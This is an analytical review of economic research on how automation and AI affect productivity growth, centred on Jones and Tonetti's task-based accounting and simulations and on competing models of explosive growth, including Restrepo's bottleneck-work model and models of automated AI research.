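No official statistics show which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, the tool listed tasks that the industry needed in 1950 and still needs today, and that people could in principle perform. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals. An industry's automated share is the simple average across its tasks.

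In private business as a whole, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, they therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

These numbers are rough, partly because the share depends on how finely the tool divides the work. If it listed factory management as ten tasks instead of one, the automated share would fall even though the factory hadn't changed. The instructions for the car industry also included a warning not to neglect tasks that machines now do entirely, such as exterior painting, which could raise the share. They also included a question about what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently left over from the instructions for agriculture. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times and calculate margins of error, but version 0.4 has none.

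### How fast machines and people improved

A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. At that moment the firm saves nothing, so the switch itself adds nothing to total factor productivity (TFP). The gain comes afterwards, because the machine goes on improving faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti express this as

TFP growth = z + h + s(k − h)

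Here h is the yearly rate at which people improve at their tasks, k is the rate at which machines improve at theirs, and s is capital's share of income. The term z covers everything else, such as better products or less waste.

National accounts contain TFP growth and s, but not h or k. To separate h from k, Jones and Tonetti first used output per worker and labour's share of income to calculate the effective productivity of labour, which rose by 2.3% a year in private business. Automation raises this measure by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. At σ = 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points, which leaves −0.1 for z and h together. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so the last term in the equation must supply 1.3 points. Capital's share averaged 35%, so machines improved by 3.6 points a year more than people did, calculated from unrounded figures.

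The table gives the results for private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021 and four industries from 1987 to 2017. The software industry includes other publishing. All figures except those in the last column are in per cent or percentage points a year.

| | TFP growth | Remaining tasks automated | People and other sources (z + h), at most | Machines' advantage (k − h), at least | TFP growth lost without further automation |
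|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2 | 1.7 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 50% |

The small improvement in people over seventy years does not include gains from better education, which the official TFP figures already exclude, or from better tools, which count as improvements in machines. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate of today would probably not be much better than one of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

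In the same accounts, the effective productivity of capital in private business fell by 1.0% a year, even though machines were improving quickly. It fell because automation spread firms' capital over more and more tasks.

The "at most" and "at least" figures in the table depend on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour, on average, as the human tasks that remain. They defend this with the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, tends to be easy for machines, while walking and handling objects tend to be easy for people and hard for machines. Tasks that take people a long time would then be among the first to be automated. The assumption is plausible, and future research could test it, but Jones and Tonetti offer no direct evidence for it.

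### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had not taken over any more tasks after 1950. They assumed that people and machines still improved at their historical rates, but that machines did only the third of tasks they already did in 1950.

In this scenario, the growth disease is severe. Capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%, so continued improvements in the machines come to add almost nothing to growth in total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is 1.0 percentage points a year lower, a reduction of 87%. Over 73 years, TFP would have risen by about 12% instead of 140%.

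Automation can therefore account for none of past growth or nearly all of it, depending on whether we count only the moment of the switch or everything the machine does afterwards. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much new companies contribute to growth. Apple and Google added very little in their first year, but a great deal if we credit their later expansion to their founding. The industries in the table lost less than private business partly because the freeze begins in 1987 for four of them, leaving less time for losses to build up. Agriculture lost less because capital already receives about two-thirds of its income and its machines had the smallest advantage.

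The 87% is a lower bound within the accounting, but it probably overstates the loss that a real freeze on automation would have caused. Inventors who couldn't automate new tasks would have worked on something else, perhaps methods that help people work faster. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would shift, but they leave this out of the accounting.

### If the tool overestimated automation

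The results for private business are fairly robust to changes in σ. At σ = 0.1, the machines' advantage is at least 2.2 points, and freezing automation would have removed 57% of TFP growth. At σ = 0.5, the advantage is at least 6.2 points and the loss is 134%, meaning that TFP would have fallen.

The estimates are much more sensitive to the automation rate. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, their advantage over people in rate of improvement would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business, and people and other sources could account for up to 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth. The advantage would fall to −1.0 in software but remain about two points in the computer industry and retail. These figures are lower bounds, so machines could still have improved faster than people where the figure is near zero, but the accounts would no longer show a difference.

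An error of that size is plausible. Assuming the 1950 figure is correct, the automation rate would be half as high if machines did 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%. The main historical finding therefore depends on whether an AI tool can distinguish 81% from 64% using what others have written about hundreds of tasks.

The estimates changed between drafts, which also indicates how uncertain they are. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version, capital productivity grew at least five percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and other sources combined. Balsinde's summary of their February seminar, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, attributes around half of past growth to automation. By the end of March, the estimated gap in productivity growth for private business was smaller, and automation's estimated contribution was much larger.

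### The loop between ideas and automation

For the simulation, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Firms spend a constant fraction of output on it, and the resulting ideas improve machines much more than people. That leads to more automation, which raises output and therefore research spending, and the cycle repeats.

Ideas also get harder to find as they accumulate, and the tasks that people still do hold output back. Whether growth accelerates depends on how strong the loop is in comparison. Jones and Tonetti summarise this in a number, Φ, which they derive for the case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Φ is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when total output, and with it spending on research and machines, rises by 1%. With a population growing at rate n, growth in output per person settles at

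growth = Φn/(1 − Φ)

If Φ is below one, each round of the loop adds less than the one before, and growth settles at a steady rate. If Φ is above one, each round adds more, and output becomes infinite in finite time.

Fitting the model to private business gives a Φ of 0.95. With population growth of 1% a year, the formula gives long-run growth of 19% a year, nearly ten times the present rate. Long-run growth would be 9% if Φ were 0.90 and 99% if it were 0.99. The measurements in the first half of the paper are not precise enough to distinguish between these values, so the long-run rate is close to meaningless as a prediction. The next few decades look much the same in all three cases, though, because an economy with a Φ near one approaches its long-run growth rate very slowly.

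The predicted acceleration also depends on the automation rate, m. Jones and Tonetti show that Φ is roughly the sum h + m/(1 − σ) divided by the current growth rate of total output, which is about 3%. With m at 1.7%, Φ is about one. If the tool overestimated automation by a factor of two, Φ is between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on whether h, the rate at which people improve, is 0.5% a year or the 1.1% that the accounts would then allow. Long-run growth would be between 1.3% and 3.4% a year, and most or all of the predicted acceleration would disappear unless machines eventually learn to do everything.

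### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti ran the model from 2020 with two rates of machine improvement. In the first simulation, machines throughout the economy keep the advantage over people that they had in private business. In the second, they have the advantage they had in the computer industry. People improve by 0.5% a year in both. The table shows the growth of income per person.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
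|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2030 | Just above 2% | 6.1% |
| Growth in 2040 | Just above 2% | 9.6% |
| Growth in 2075 | 2.5% | Output already infinite, unless some tasks always need people |
| Final growth if some tasks always need people | About 0.5% | About 0.5% |

On the slow path, growth increases so gradually that people would have trouble noticing. The draft's estimate of income per person in 2060 is only 13% above what steady 2% growth would produce. Even that looks high, because the draft's growth rates imply a gap of about 6% in 2060, rising to 13% around 2075.

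The slow path is also nearly the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task, people permanently keep about 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero. Whether some work will always need people therefore makes almost no difference to growth this century, although it determines long-run growth.

On the fast path, income per person is 2.4 times its old trend by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite output is impossible, so the model no longer describes an economy by then. A simplified formula that uses only Φ and the starting growth rate would put that point 23 years after the start. The full model takes about 40 years to reach it, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the slower pace to weak links.

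This fast path starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, but American income per person has grown much more slowly than that since then, so the economy did not take the path in 2020. If it joined the path in 2026 instead, growth would pass 6% around 2036 and approach 10% around 2046, and output would become infinite in the mid-2060s.

Even on the fast path, the whole economy is less dynamic than the computer industry. TFP in that industry grew by 12.8% a year, of which only 3.9 points came from the machines' advantage. The other 9.0 came from people and other sources, probably including better products. The simulation includes the machines' advantage but leaves out these other sources. That may be reasonable, since a restaurant or a building firm can't improve its product the way a chip maker can. But growth could still be faster than the fast path. It could also be slower than the slow path, given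 what halving the automation rate does to Φ.

The simulations have kept changing too. Jones's slides from February 2026 contain only one set, fitted to the historical record, while his slides from May contain both sets. The slow path is almost unchanged from the March draft, but growth on the fast path, now labelled "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040.

### Objections to extrapolating from the past

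Coey wrote his critique in March 2026 in response to an earlier draft, in which output was only 4% above trend by 2040. He considers the model a reasonable way to measure what automation has done so far, but says there is nothing particularly "AI" about it, since a growth economist ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. In effect, he argues that the forecast assumes its answer. A model that takes its parameters from several decades of ordinary automation and holds them fixed will predict more of the same, and it can't take account of evidence about AI from the last three to five years.

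One of those parameters describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Coey suggests that AI could weaken this effect by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If, for the same research effort, each doubling of the stock of ideas cut its growth rate to a quarter instead of an eighth, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, even with machines improving at their historical pace. Output would then eventually become infinite instead of settling at steady growth, though by Jones and Tonetti's simplified formula this would take more than a century. Coey is right that the long-run result depends on the assumption, but changing it does not by itself bring rapid growth within the next few decades.

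Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it does not separately account for advances in AI that make further advances in AI easier. In the model, AI research speeds up only as fast as research in general, which speeds up only as fast as the economy that pays for it. This is a more serious omission, because AI companies already use AI to build better AI, and that feedback loop could run much faster than the one in the model. How much it would raise growth depends on the weak links outside AI research, and Coey does not estimate this. He admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

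The fast path partly addresses his complaint, since it shows what happens if AI breaks with the historical pattern. But it is based on another industry's record, and Jones and Tonetti give no method for deciding which record AI will follow.

Bayesian Investor expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems built for one task gave way to systems whose learning carries over to other tasks, but that the effects were still too small to appear in the data on past automation, which end between 2017 and 2023. More recent evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that has found very rapid growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete. Bayesian Investor expects physical work to follow the same pattern, with robots as capable as a typical worker by around 2030.

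The argument depends mostly on the step from computer work to physical work. METR's results are good evidence that the long tail of slow-to-automate cognitive tasks may be shorter than the historical record implies, but they are weaker evidence about physical work such as an electrician's. Bayesian Investor argues that the software for robots now mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining obstacles are ordinary hardware engineering. But that engineering, and building millions of robots, can also take years.

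Bayesian Investor says that these assumptions should produce the faster forecast in Jones and Tonetti's model, but did not run the model. A simplified calculation suggests that they can. Suppose machines can do every task from 2030, with investment, wear and initial output per machine as in the earlier example of full automation that starts at 4% growth. If machines improve by 10% a year, as on the fast path, growth is 13% in 2030 and reaches 30% in about 2041. If they improve by only 4.1% a year, as on the slow path, growth starts at about 7% and reaches 30% in about 2063. The forecast therefore requires that robots can replace people almost everywhere by 2030 and that machines of all kinds then improve as quickly as computers have.

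Bayesian Investor also attributes the slow growth in the simulations almost entirely to the low σ, which a later draft reduces to 0.2, rather than to the rate of automation. But both paths use the same σ, and one leads to growth of 2.5% in 2075 while the other leads to infinite output before 2060. The difference comes from how fast machines improve and take over tasks. This strengthens Bayesian Investor's case, because someone can accept a low σ and still expect explosive growth if automation speeds up enough.

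### Which path Jones considers likely

Charles Jones sets out two scenarios in "A.I. and Our Economic Future" (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026). In one, AI automates software, then other cognitive work, then physical work through better robots, and growth accelerates dramatically. In the other, AI is "business as usual".

One argument that AI may maintain growth rather than speed it up is that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the trend. Jones's explanation is that the ideas within any one technology run out, and each new technology made up for the fading contribution of the last. On this account, growth would have fallen below 2% without electricity, and AI may be the next technology to keep it from falling. Jones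 describes this as a hypothesis that fits the data, not an established result.

Taylor (2026), the journal's managing editor, reads the essay as giving strong reasons to expect a modest effect on growth for a decade or two. Jones is less definite and gives no probabilities. He calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, though weak links will probably slow the acceleration. Kling (2026), in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, quotes him as saying that both scenarios are possible and that his perspective "will likely prove to be incorrect on many dimensions".

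In an interview for Stanford's business school (McDowell 2026), Jones called the two scenarios extremes. He doubted that growth would become much faster within three to five years, but saw no reason why it couldn't within twenty-five. He said that extending the 2% line for another thirty years used to be a very good guide to the future, but that he no longer thinks it is. He also said that faster growth takes about 75 years to become noticeable in his simulations, but that is true only of the slow path, so his own expectation seems to lie between the two.

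In talks in February and May, Jones said he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. To show how long such changes take, he points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. He also warns that the dangers, unlike the benefits, are not delayed, because someone using AI to attack the financial system needs to break only one link in the chain.

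## Models in which growth becomes very fast before everything is automated

The weak-link models limit how far output can rise while people still do some of the work, but not how quickly it can reach that limit. A 72-fold rise in output within a generation would be the largest boom in history, even if growth then stopped. Some economists and forecasters go further and argue that growth may not need the work people still do, that machines may take over tasks too quickly for the remaining ones to hold growth back, or that much of the change would not show up in GDP.

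### How far output can rise and how fast

If machines take over 95% of tasks at σ = 0.3 and the displaced workers move to the rest, output can rise at most 72-fold. If that rise were spread evenly over 20 years, output would grow by 24% a year, about eight times the recent rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets a higher threshold of 30% a year for explosive growth in world output. But growth would probably be uneven. If it sped up and then slowed down smoothly, with nine-tenths of the rise (on a logarithmic scale) falling within the 20 years, it would peak at about 37% a year.

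The ceiling depends on σ and the share of tasks that people keep. Growth before reaching it depends on how quickly machines take over the other tasks. The table below assumes unlimited machine work in every automated task, workers who move freely between tasks, and no other progress.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Years until people do only 5% of them | Growth per year, σ = 0.3 | Growth per year, σ = 0.5 |
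|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 175 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 58 | 7.6% | 11% |
| 10% | 28 | 16% | 23% |
| 17% | 16 | 31% | 45% |

The first row uses Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American private business since 1950, and the last row uses a rate ten times as fast. A low σ therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth in the next few decades by itself, and a high ceiling doesn't make it likely.

The blog post *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* uses a model that Tom Davidson built in 2023, in which the share of tasks AI can do rises with the amount of computation used to train the largest AI system. The post adds a permanent limit on that share.

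| Most tasks AI can ever do | Peak growth of world output | Years with growth of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | From 2037, without end |
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 |
| 20% | 6% | None |

Even if people kept a fifth of all tasks forever, growth would temporarily exceed 30%. In another set of simulations, every task can eventually be automated, but some need far more computation than others. When 30% of tasks need up to a billion times more computation, growth reaches double digits 24 years before full automation and peaks at 35%.

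Automation alone could not produce the burst of growth in the 95% row. If growth rose steadily from 10% a year to the peak of 71% and then fell back over those 47 years, output would multiply more than a millionfold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that Davidson's model and similar ones set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, which puts the ceiling for 95% automation between 400-fold and about 9,000-fold. The rest of the rise must come from sources the ceiling leaves out, most likely rapid progress in the tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at those tasks by only 0.5% a year, which would add about a quarter to output over 47 years.

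A defender of the weak-link argument can also doubt the speed of automation in these simulations, where firms use AI for a task as soon as it can do it. The blog post itself says that growth depends on what firms deploy, not on what AI is capable of. It mentions a startup that dropped a plan to have an AI model give a lawyer live instructions in court after state bar associations threatened criminal charges. If slow adoption meant that AI took over 95% of tasks in 58 years instead of 16, growth at σ = 0.3 would fall from 31% a year to less than 8%.

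Displaced workers also have to move into the remaining tasks. If they all stayed idle, the ceiling at σ = 0.3 would be 3.6-fold instead of 72-fold, and reaching it in 20 years would take growth of only 6.6% a year. A fast transition makes this move harder because workers have less time to retrain.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed such objections in *Explosive Growth from AI*, a 2023 review for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They started from the view that labour is probably the only important input that an economy cannot expand in step with its output. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They considered high confidence unwarranted because many of the counterarguments were plausible and every model of growth had weaknesses.

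### Work that growth may not need

People might keep doing a good deal of work without slowing growth at all. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra hour of it, also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include growing food, producing energy, moving goods, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. All other work is supplementary (called "accessory" in the July draft). The economy can keep growing while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Hospitality, crafts, literature and the work of academic economists may be supplementary.

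The model assumes that people discover how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, which is how Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence. This includes physical work, with computers controlling the machinery. The model also assumes that computing power grows without limit. Firms then automate all bottleneck work, because its price would otherwise keep rising until machines became worthwhile. They may leave some supplementary work to people because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

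If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + C)

where Q is the economy's computing power, C is the computing power that would replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit. People and machines now add to each other's output instead of limiting it. Suppose Q and C are equal at first and Q grows by 30% a year. Output grows by 15% in the first year and by about 28% a year after ten years, while labour's share of income falls from 50% to 7%. In Baumol's 1967 model, an economy that starts with the same 15% slows to 1.4% in those ten years. In Restrepo's equation the fast part takes over spending, and in Baumol's the slow part does.

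Growth in this model settles at the growth rate of computing power. Automated research raises it further, to

growth = q(1 + 1/β)

where q is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti's assumption, that each doubling of the stock of ideas cuts its growth to an eighth for the same effort, corresponds to a β of 3. Computing power that grows by 30% a year then produces growth of 40%. Output never becomes infinite in finite time, because that would require an explosion in computing power itself.

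In Restrepo's model, AI can do every task, and people keep some only because their work stays cheap. The result therefore doesn't extend to tasks that no machine could do at any cost, and Baumol's argument would still apply to any of those that were bottlenecks. The definition of supplementary work is strict. If σ is constant, even well above 1, the value of an extra hour in a task of fixed size keeps rising with output, so no work counts as supplementary unless tasks are perfect substitutes.

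In their *Discussion* of Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) relax the first premise. They point out that AI need only master a set of tasks sufficient for unlimited growth, and they give an example of an economy in which any single task would be enough. Such an economy can do without athletes, for instance, even if no machine could ever replace them. But the example works because buyers will pay only a limited price for any missing task, and whether real buyers do so is the point in dispute.

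The same discussants give the best reply on Baumol's side. Restrepo's equation combines what firms can produce with what people want, and it assumes that people want the same mix of things however rich they become. Long-run evidence shows that people shift their spending towards health care, entertainment and education as they get richer. Work that looks supplementary today could therefore take up most of future spending. For example, if people who have every manufactured good they want spend their extra income on being served in restaurants by other people, the supply of waiters will limit the growth of what they value, even though nobody needs restaurants to survive.

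Thompson and colleagues also question Restrepo's assumption that computing power will keep growing. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–18, although the graphics chips that run AI kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can make up for slower hardware. Between 2014 and 2023, they had the same effect on training language models as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. But algorithms have theoretical limits too. If progress in both hardware and algorithms slowed, more computing power would require proportionally more spending on chips, buildings and electricity.

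Cost can delay automation long after it becomes possible. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already perform. It found that for some of them, employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Machines that build machines

Chips, robots and power plants might multiply even if restaurants and theatres never improved. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe an economy in which machines can make more machines without human help. The stock of machines then grows at

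growth = sA − d

where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, s is the share of that capacity that goes into building machines, and d is the share of machines that wear out. If each machine can build one more a year, 35% of capacity goes into building and 5% of machines wear out, the stock grows by 30% a year. An industrial sector like this expands itself, with no need for growth in the workforce or new technology.

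Consumers benefit only to the extent that machines can help produce what they buy. Suppose capital accounts for a third of the cost of consumer products, labour accounts for the rest, and the workforce is constant. If σ between capital and labour is 0.5, consumption is 45% higher after ten years in which the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, and it can never rise by more than 50%. If σ is 1, consumption grows by about 9% a year without limit. Trammell and Korinek regard this case as possible but set it aside, because it requires σ to be exactly one in consumer industries while machines fully replace labour in industry.

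GDP growth is an average of the growth in machine output and in consumption, weighted by spending on each, as in Ngai and Pissarides's model. If a quarter of spending goes on machines and consumption has stopped growing, 30% annual growth in machine output raises GDP by about 7% a year. GDP could grow by nearly 30% a year only if almost all spending went on machines.

That raises the question of who would pay for them. Most investors buy a machine because it will eventually help make something that people consume. Once workers in consumer services have all the equipment they can use, another robot adds little to anyone's living standards, and the return on building it falls. Investment might continue if owners wanted the machines for another purpose, such as making weapons for governments or providing computing power for companies' research. A self-expanding industrial sector could then become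 enormous while ordinary consumption hardly changed.

The sector must also have no weak links of its own. If people still had to do one necessary step in mining copper or installing power lines, that step would limit growth in machine-building, just as unautomated work limits growth in the rest of the economy. So this one sector must be fully automated while the wider economy is only partly automated, and the sector includes much physical work that has been slow to automate.

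Natural resources are the other possible constraint. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income below 5% and note that the sunlight reaching Earth carries more than 5,000 times as much energy as people use. They assume σ = 1 between natural resources and everything else. Growth then settles at the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. If technology improves by 1% a year, raising capital's share from 33% to 95% raises growth from 1.5% to 20%. With 5% of income still going to resources, output cannot become infinite in finite time, but it can grow faster than anyone living today has seen. If σ between resources and machines is below one, a scarce resource such as copper or land eventually stops growth, however small its share of income is now, so an economy without workers could still develop Baumol's disease.

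### Automation that speeds itself up

The cost disease makes labour more expensive relative to machines, which encourages firms to replace workers. Trammell and Korinek show that this alone can lead to full automation, as long as machines can do all the work at some cost. Suppose a robot can replace an hour of human work for $100, when the hourly wage is $30 and rises by 2% a year. The robot becomes cheaper than the worker after 61 years, even if its cost stays at $100. If its cost falls by 10% a year, it becomes cheaper in less than ten years.

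Data can push automation in the same direction. *Data-Driven Automation* models machines that learn from the data that production generates. In this model, a low σ, which holds back growth in Baumol's argument, leads to the automation of every task. Because output needs every task, the economy keeps doing the ones for which it has little data. That work generates the missing data, and machines eventually take over those tasks. If tasks were easy to replace, production could concentrate on the ones that machines already did well, and the others might never produce enough data for machines to learn them.

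Machines eventually do almost everything if σ is no greater than 1/η, where η measures how strongly machine productivity responds to data. If data from one task also helps with others, automation can spread through the economy whatever σ is. For example, data from driving a lorry might help a robot move around a warehouse. But if data from one task helps little with others, a few industries with plenty of data may become almost fully automated long before the rest.

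The speed of automation depends on investment. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks left to people follows a power law, so it declines ever more slowly. If the share halved each time the elapsed time doubled, people would do 50% of the tasks after ten years, 25% after 20, 12.5% after 40 and 6.25% after 80. In the model, growth explodes in finite time only if firms add machines, but it does so even if extra data quickly loses value and machines wear out fast.

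That result concerns only the eventual outcome, so it is consistent with a growth explosion in 2040 or three centuries from now. It also assumes that enough data can make a machine good at any task. But people may still have to calm confused patients, however much data accumulates on how nurses do it, if the patients want a human being or no robot can move as a nurse does.

Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model quantifies a similar loop, in which AI replaces labour in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more computing power and better AI. It uses a σ of 0.61, which makes tasks complements but is about twice the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. If machines take over 95% of tasks and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output can rise at most about 2,200-fold at σ = 0.61, compared with 72-fold at σ = 0.3. Growth of 30% a year could continue for 29 years before reaching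 the higher limit. No direct measurement of substitution between tasks supports either value of σ.

### When AI does the research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models AI improving AI through several fields of research that help one another. For example, better software helps design better chips, and better chips run more software. A richer economy can also pay for more of both. In a simulation based on recent AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated.

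Their January draft, *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, gives a simple condition for this kind of explosion:

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/α > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one of four areas: making goods and services (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) and all other research (A). Each r is the number of times a technology doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Labour's share of income, α, is 0.6. The draft sets r at about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for other technology. If AI did the same share of tasks in all four areas, a share of 13% would be enough for explosive growth.

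The threshold is so low partly because the draft sets σ at one and leaves out bottlenecks, as the draft acknowledges. The threshold also depends on the chip industry's past success. The next table applies the condition to an economy where software research is fully automated and everything else is 5% automated, and shows what happens if the returns to research are lower than the draft assumes.

| Returns to research | Sum of the terms | Explosion? |
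|---|---|---|
| Software 1, chips 5 | 1.33 | Yes |
| Software 1, chips 1 | 1.13 | Yes |
| Software 0.83, chips 5 | 1.16 | Yes |
| Software 0.83, chips 1 | 0.96 | No |

The value of 0.83 is the bottom of the draft's range for software, which is based on chess programs and computer vision rather than today's leading AI systems. The lower value for chips is only an illustration, but transistors may be approaching physical limits, according to the draft. The explosion still happens if only one of the two values is this low, but not if both are.

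The published version of the paper reports that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. The first table in this section gives an idea of the speed required. At σ = 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the rate that Jones and Tonetti found for the past. The question is then whether AI research, or the whole economy, is likely to keep up that pace.

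Tadepalli studied this question for AI research alone, using a model in which the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power are fixed. In this model, better software can make AI progress accelerate indefinitely only if capability and efficiency both improve quickly enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research that a given quantity of computing power produces on those tasks.

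If AI improves only in efficiency, it does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to humans hold research back, as in Baumol's argument. If only its capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks. A laboratory with 100 people and enough computing power to do the work of 1,000 more would have the equivalent of only 1,100 researchers, even with full automation. Progress then slows because ideas keep getting harder to find.

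To estimate capability, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and software accounts for an estimated 46% of the progress. These figures, combined with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, imply that software progress alone shrinks the human share of AI research by about 69% a year. The comparable figure for private business since 1950 is 1.7% a year.

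Both conditions compare progress with the growth of research effort. A return above one is enough for acceleration, and the central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, and AI progress accelerates indefinitely | 49% |
| Efficiency alone is too slow | 37% |
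| Capability alone is too slow, so human tasks hold research back | 7% |
| Both are too slow | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not a probability, because the ranges only cover the published evidence. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable. Leftover human tasks are the sole obstacle in only 7% of draws, while efficiency gives the lower return in 80%. The result for capability also depends less on σ than one might expect. The central estimate uses GATE's σ of 0.61, but with the other inputs unchanged, the return would be 1.9 at σ = 0.3 and still 1.35 at σ = 0. When the human share of tasks falls this quickly, the acceleration does not stop even if tasks cannot substitute for one another at all.

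This is strong evidence against dismissing an acceleration in AI research on the basis of a low σ alone, but the model has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI. METR's tests use tasks that researchers can set and score, and choosing a promising research direction may not resemble a longer version of one of them. If a few tasks like choosing a direction always needed people, capability would eventually stop improving and human work would limit research. Second, the model leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and train new systems. A shortage of it could slow research even if AI did all the thinking.

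An acceleration inside AI laboratories might not spread quickly to the rest of the economy, either. Better software can design a power station, but people or machines still have to build it. Davidson and colleagues include links between sectors for this reason. The strength of their result depends on how soon AI can do a modest share of the tasks outside software, and 5% of tasks across the whole economy is much more work than 5% of office tasks.

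Erdil's recent forecasts depend on the same feedback loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively within three years on a fixed pool of computing power. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Tadepalli's 49% figure has no deadline, so it does not settle their disagreement.

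Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The 2023 review gave roughly even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100. The two forecasts describe different events, but Erdil's later forecast implies much faster automation. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would matter more for the weak-link argument than another advance in software, because so many tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list are physical.

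### When GDP misses the change

An economy can stop growing after a boom that has made people much richer. Suppose half of spending initially goes on things AI can make almost free, the other half goes on services whose productivity never improves, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. Output then cannot exceed four times its starting level. If it gets close to that ceiling within 15 years, growth averages nearly 10% a year and then falls towards zero. Growth figures for the following decade would show stagnation, although people would be about four times as well off as before the boom.

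On this view, arguments about the final growth rate distract from more useful questions, such as which products AI will make abundant and how much people will value them. That is a fair criticism of anyone who infers from the cost disease that AI will change little, but it does not support a forecast of lasting explosive growth. The national accounts would record the fourfold rise while it happened. The real disagreement is therefore about how high the ceiling is and how fast the economy would approach it.

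New products are harder to measure in the accounts. A chained index misses the benefit of having a product for the first time, because the product had no price the year before. In a fully automated economy with a fixed stock of machines, all progress could consist of inventing new products. If each one costs as much to make as the product it replaces in people's budgets, and nothing already on sale becomes cheaper, measured growth is zero even though people have more to choose from every year.

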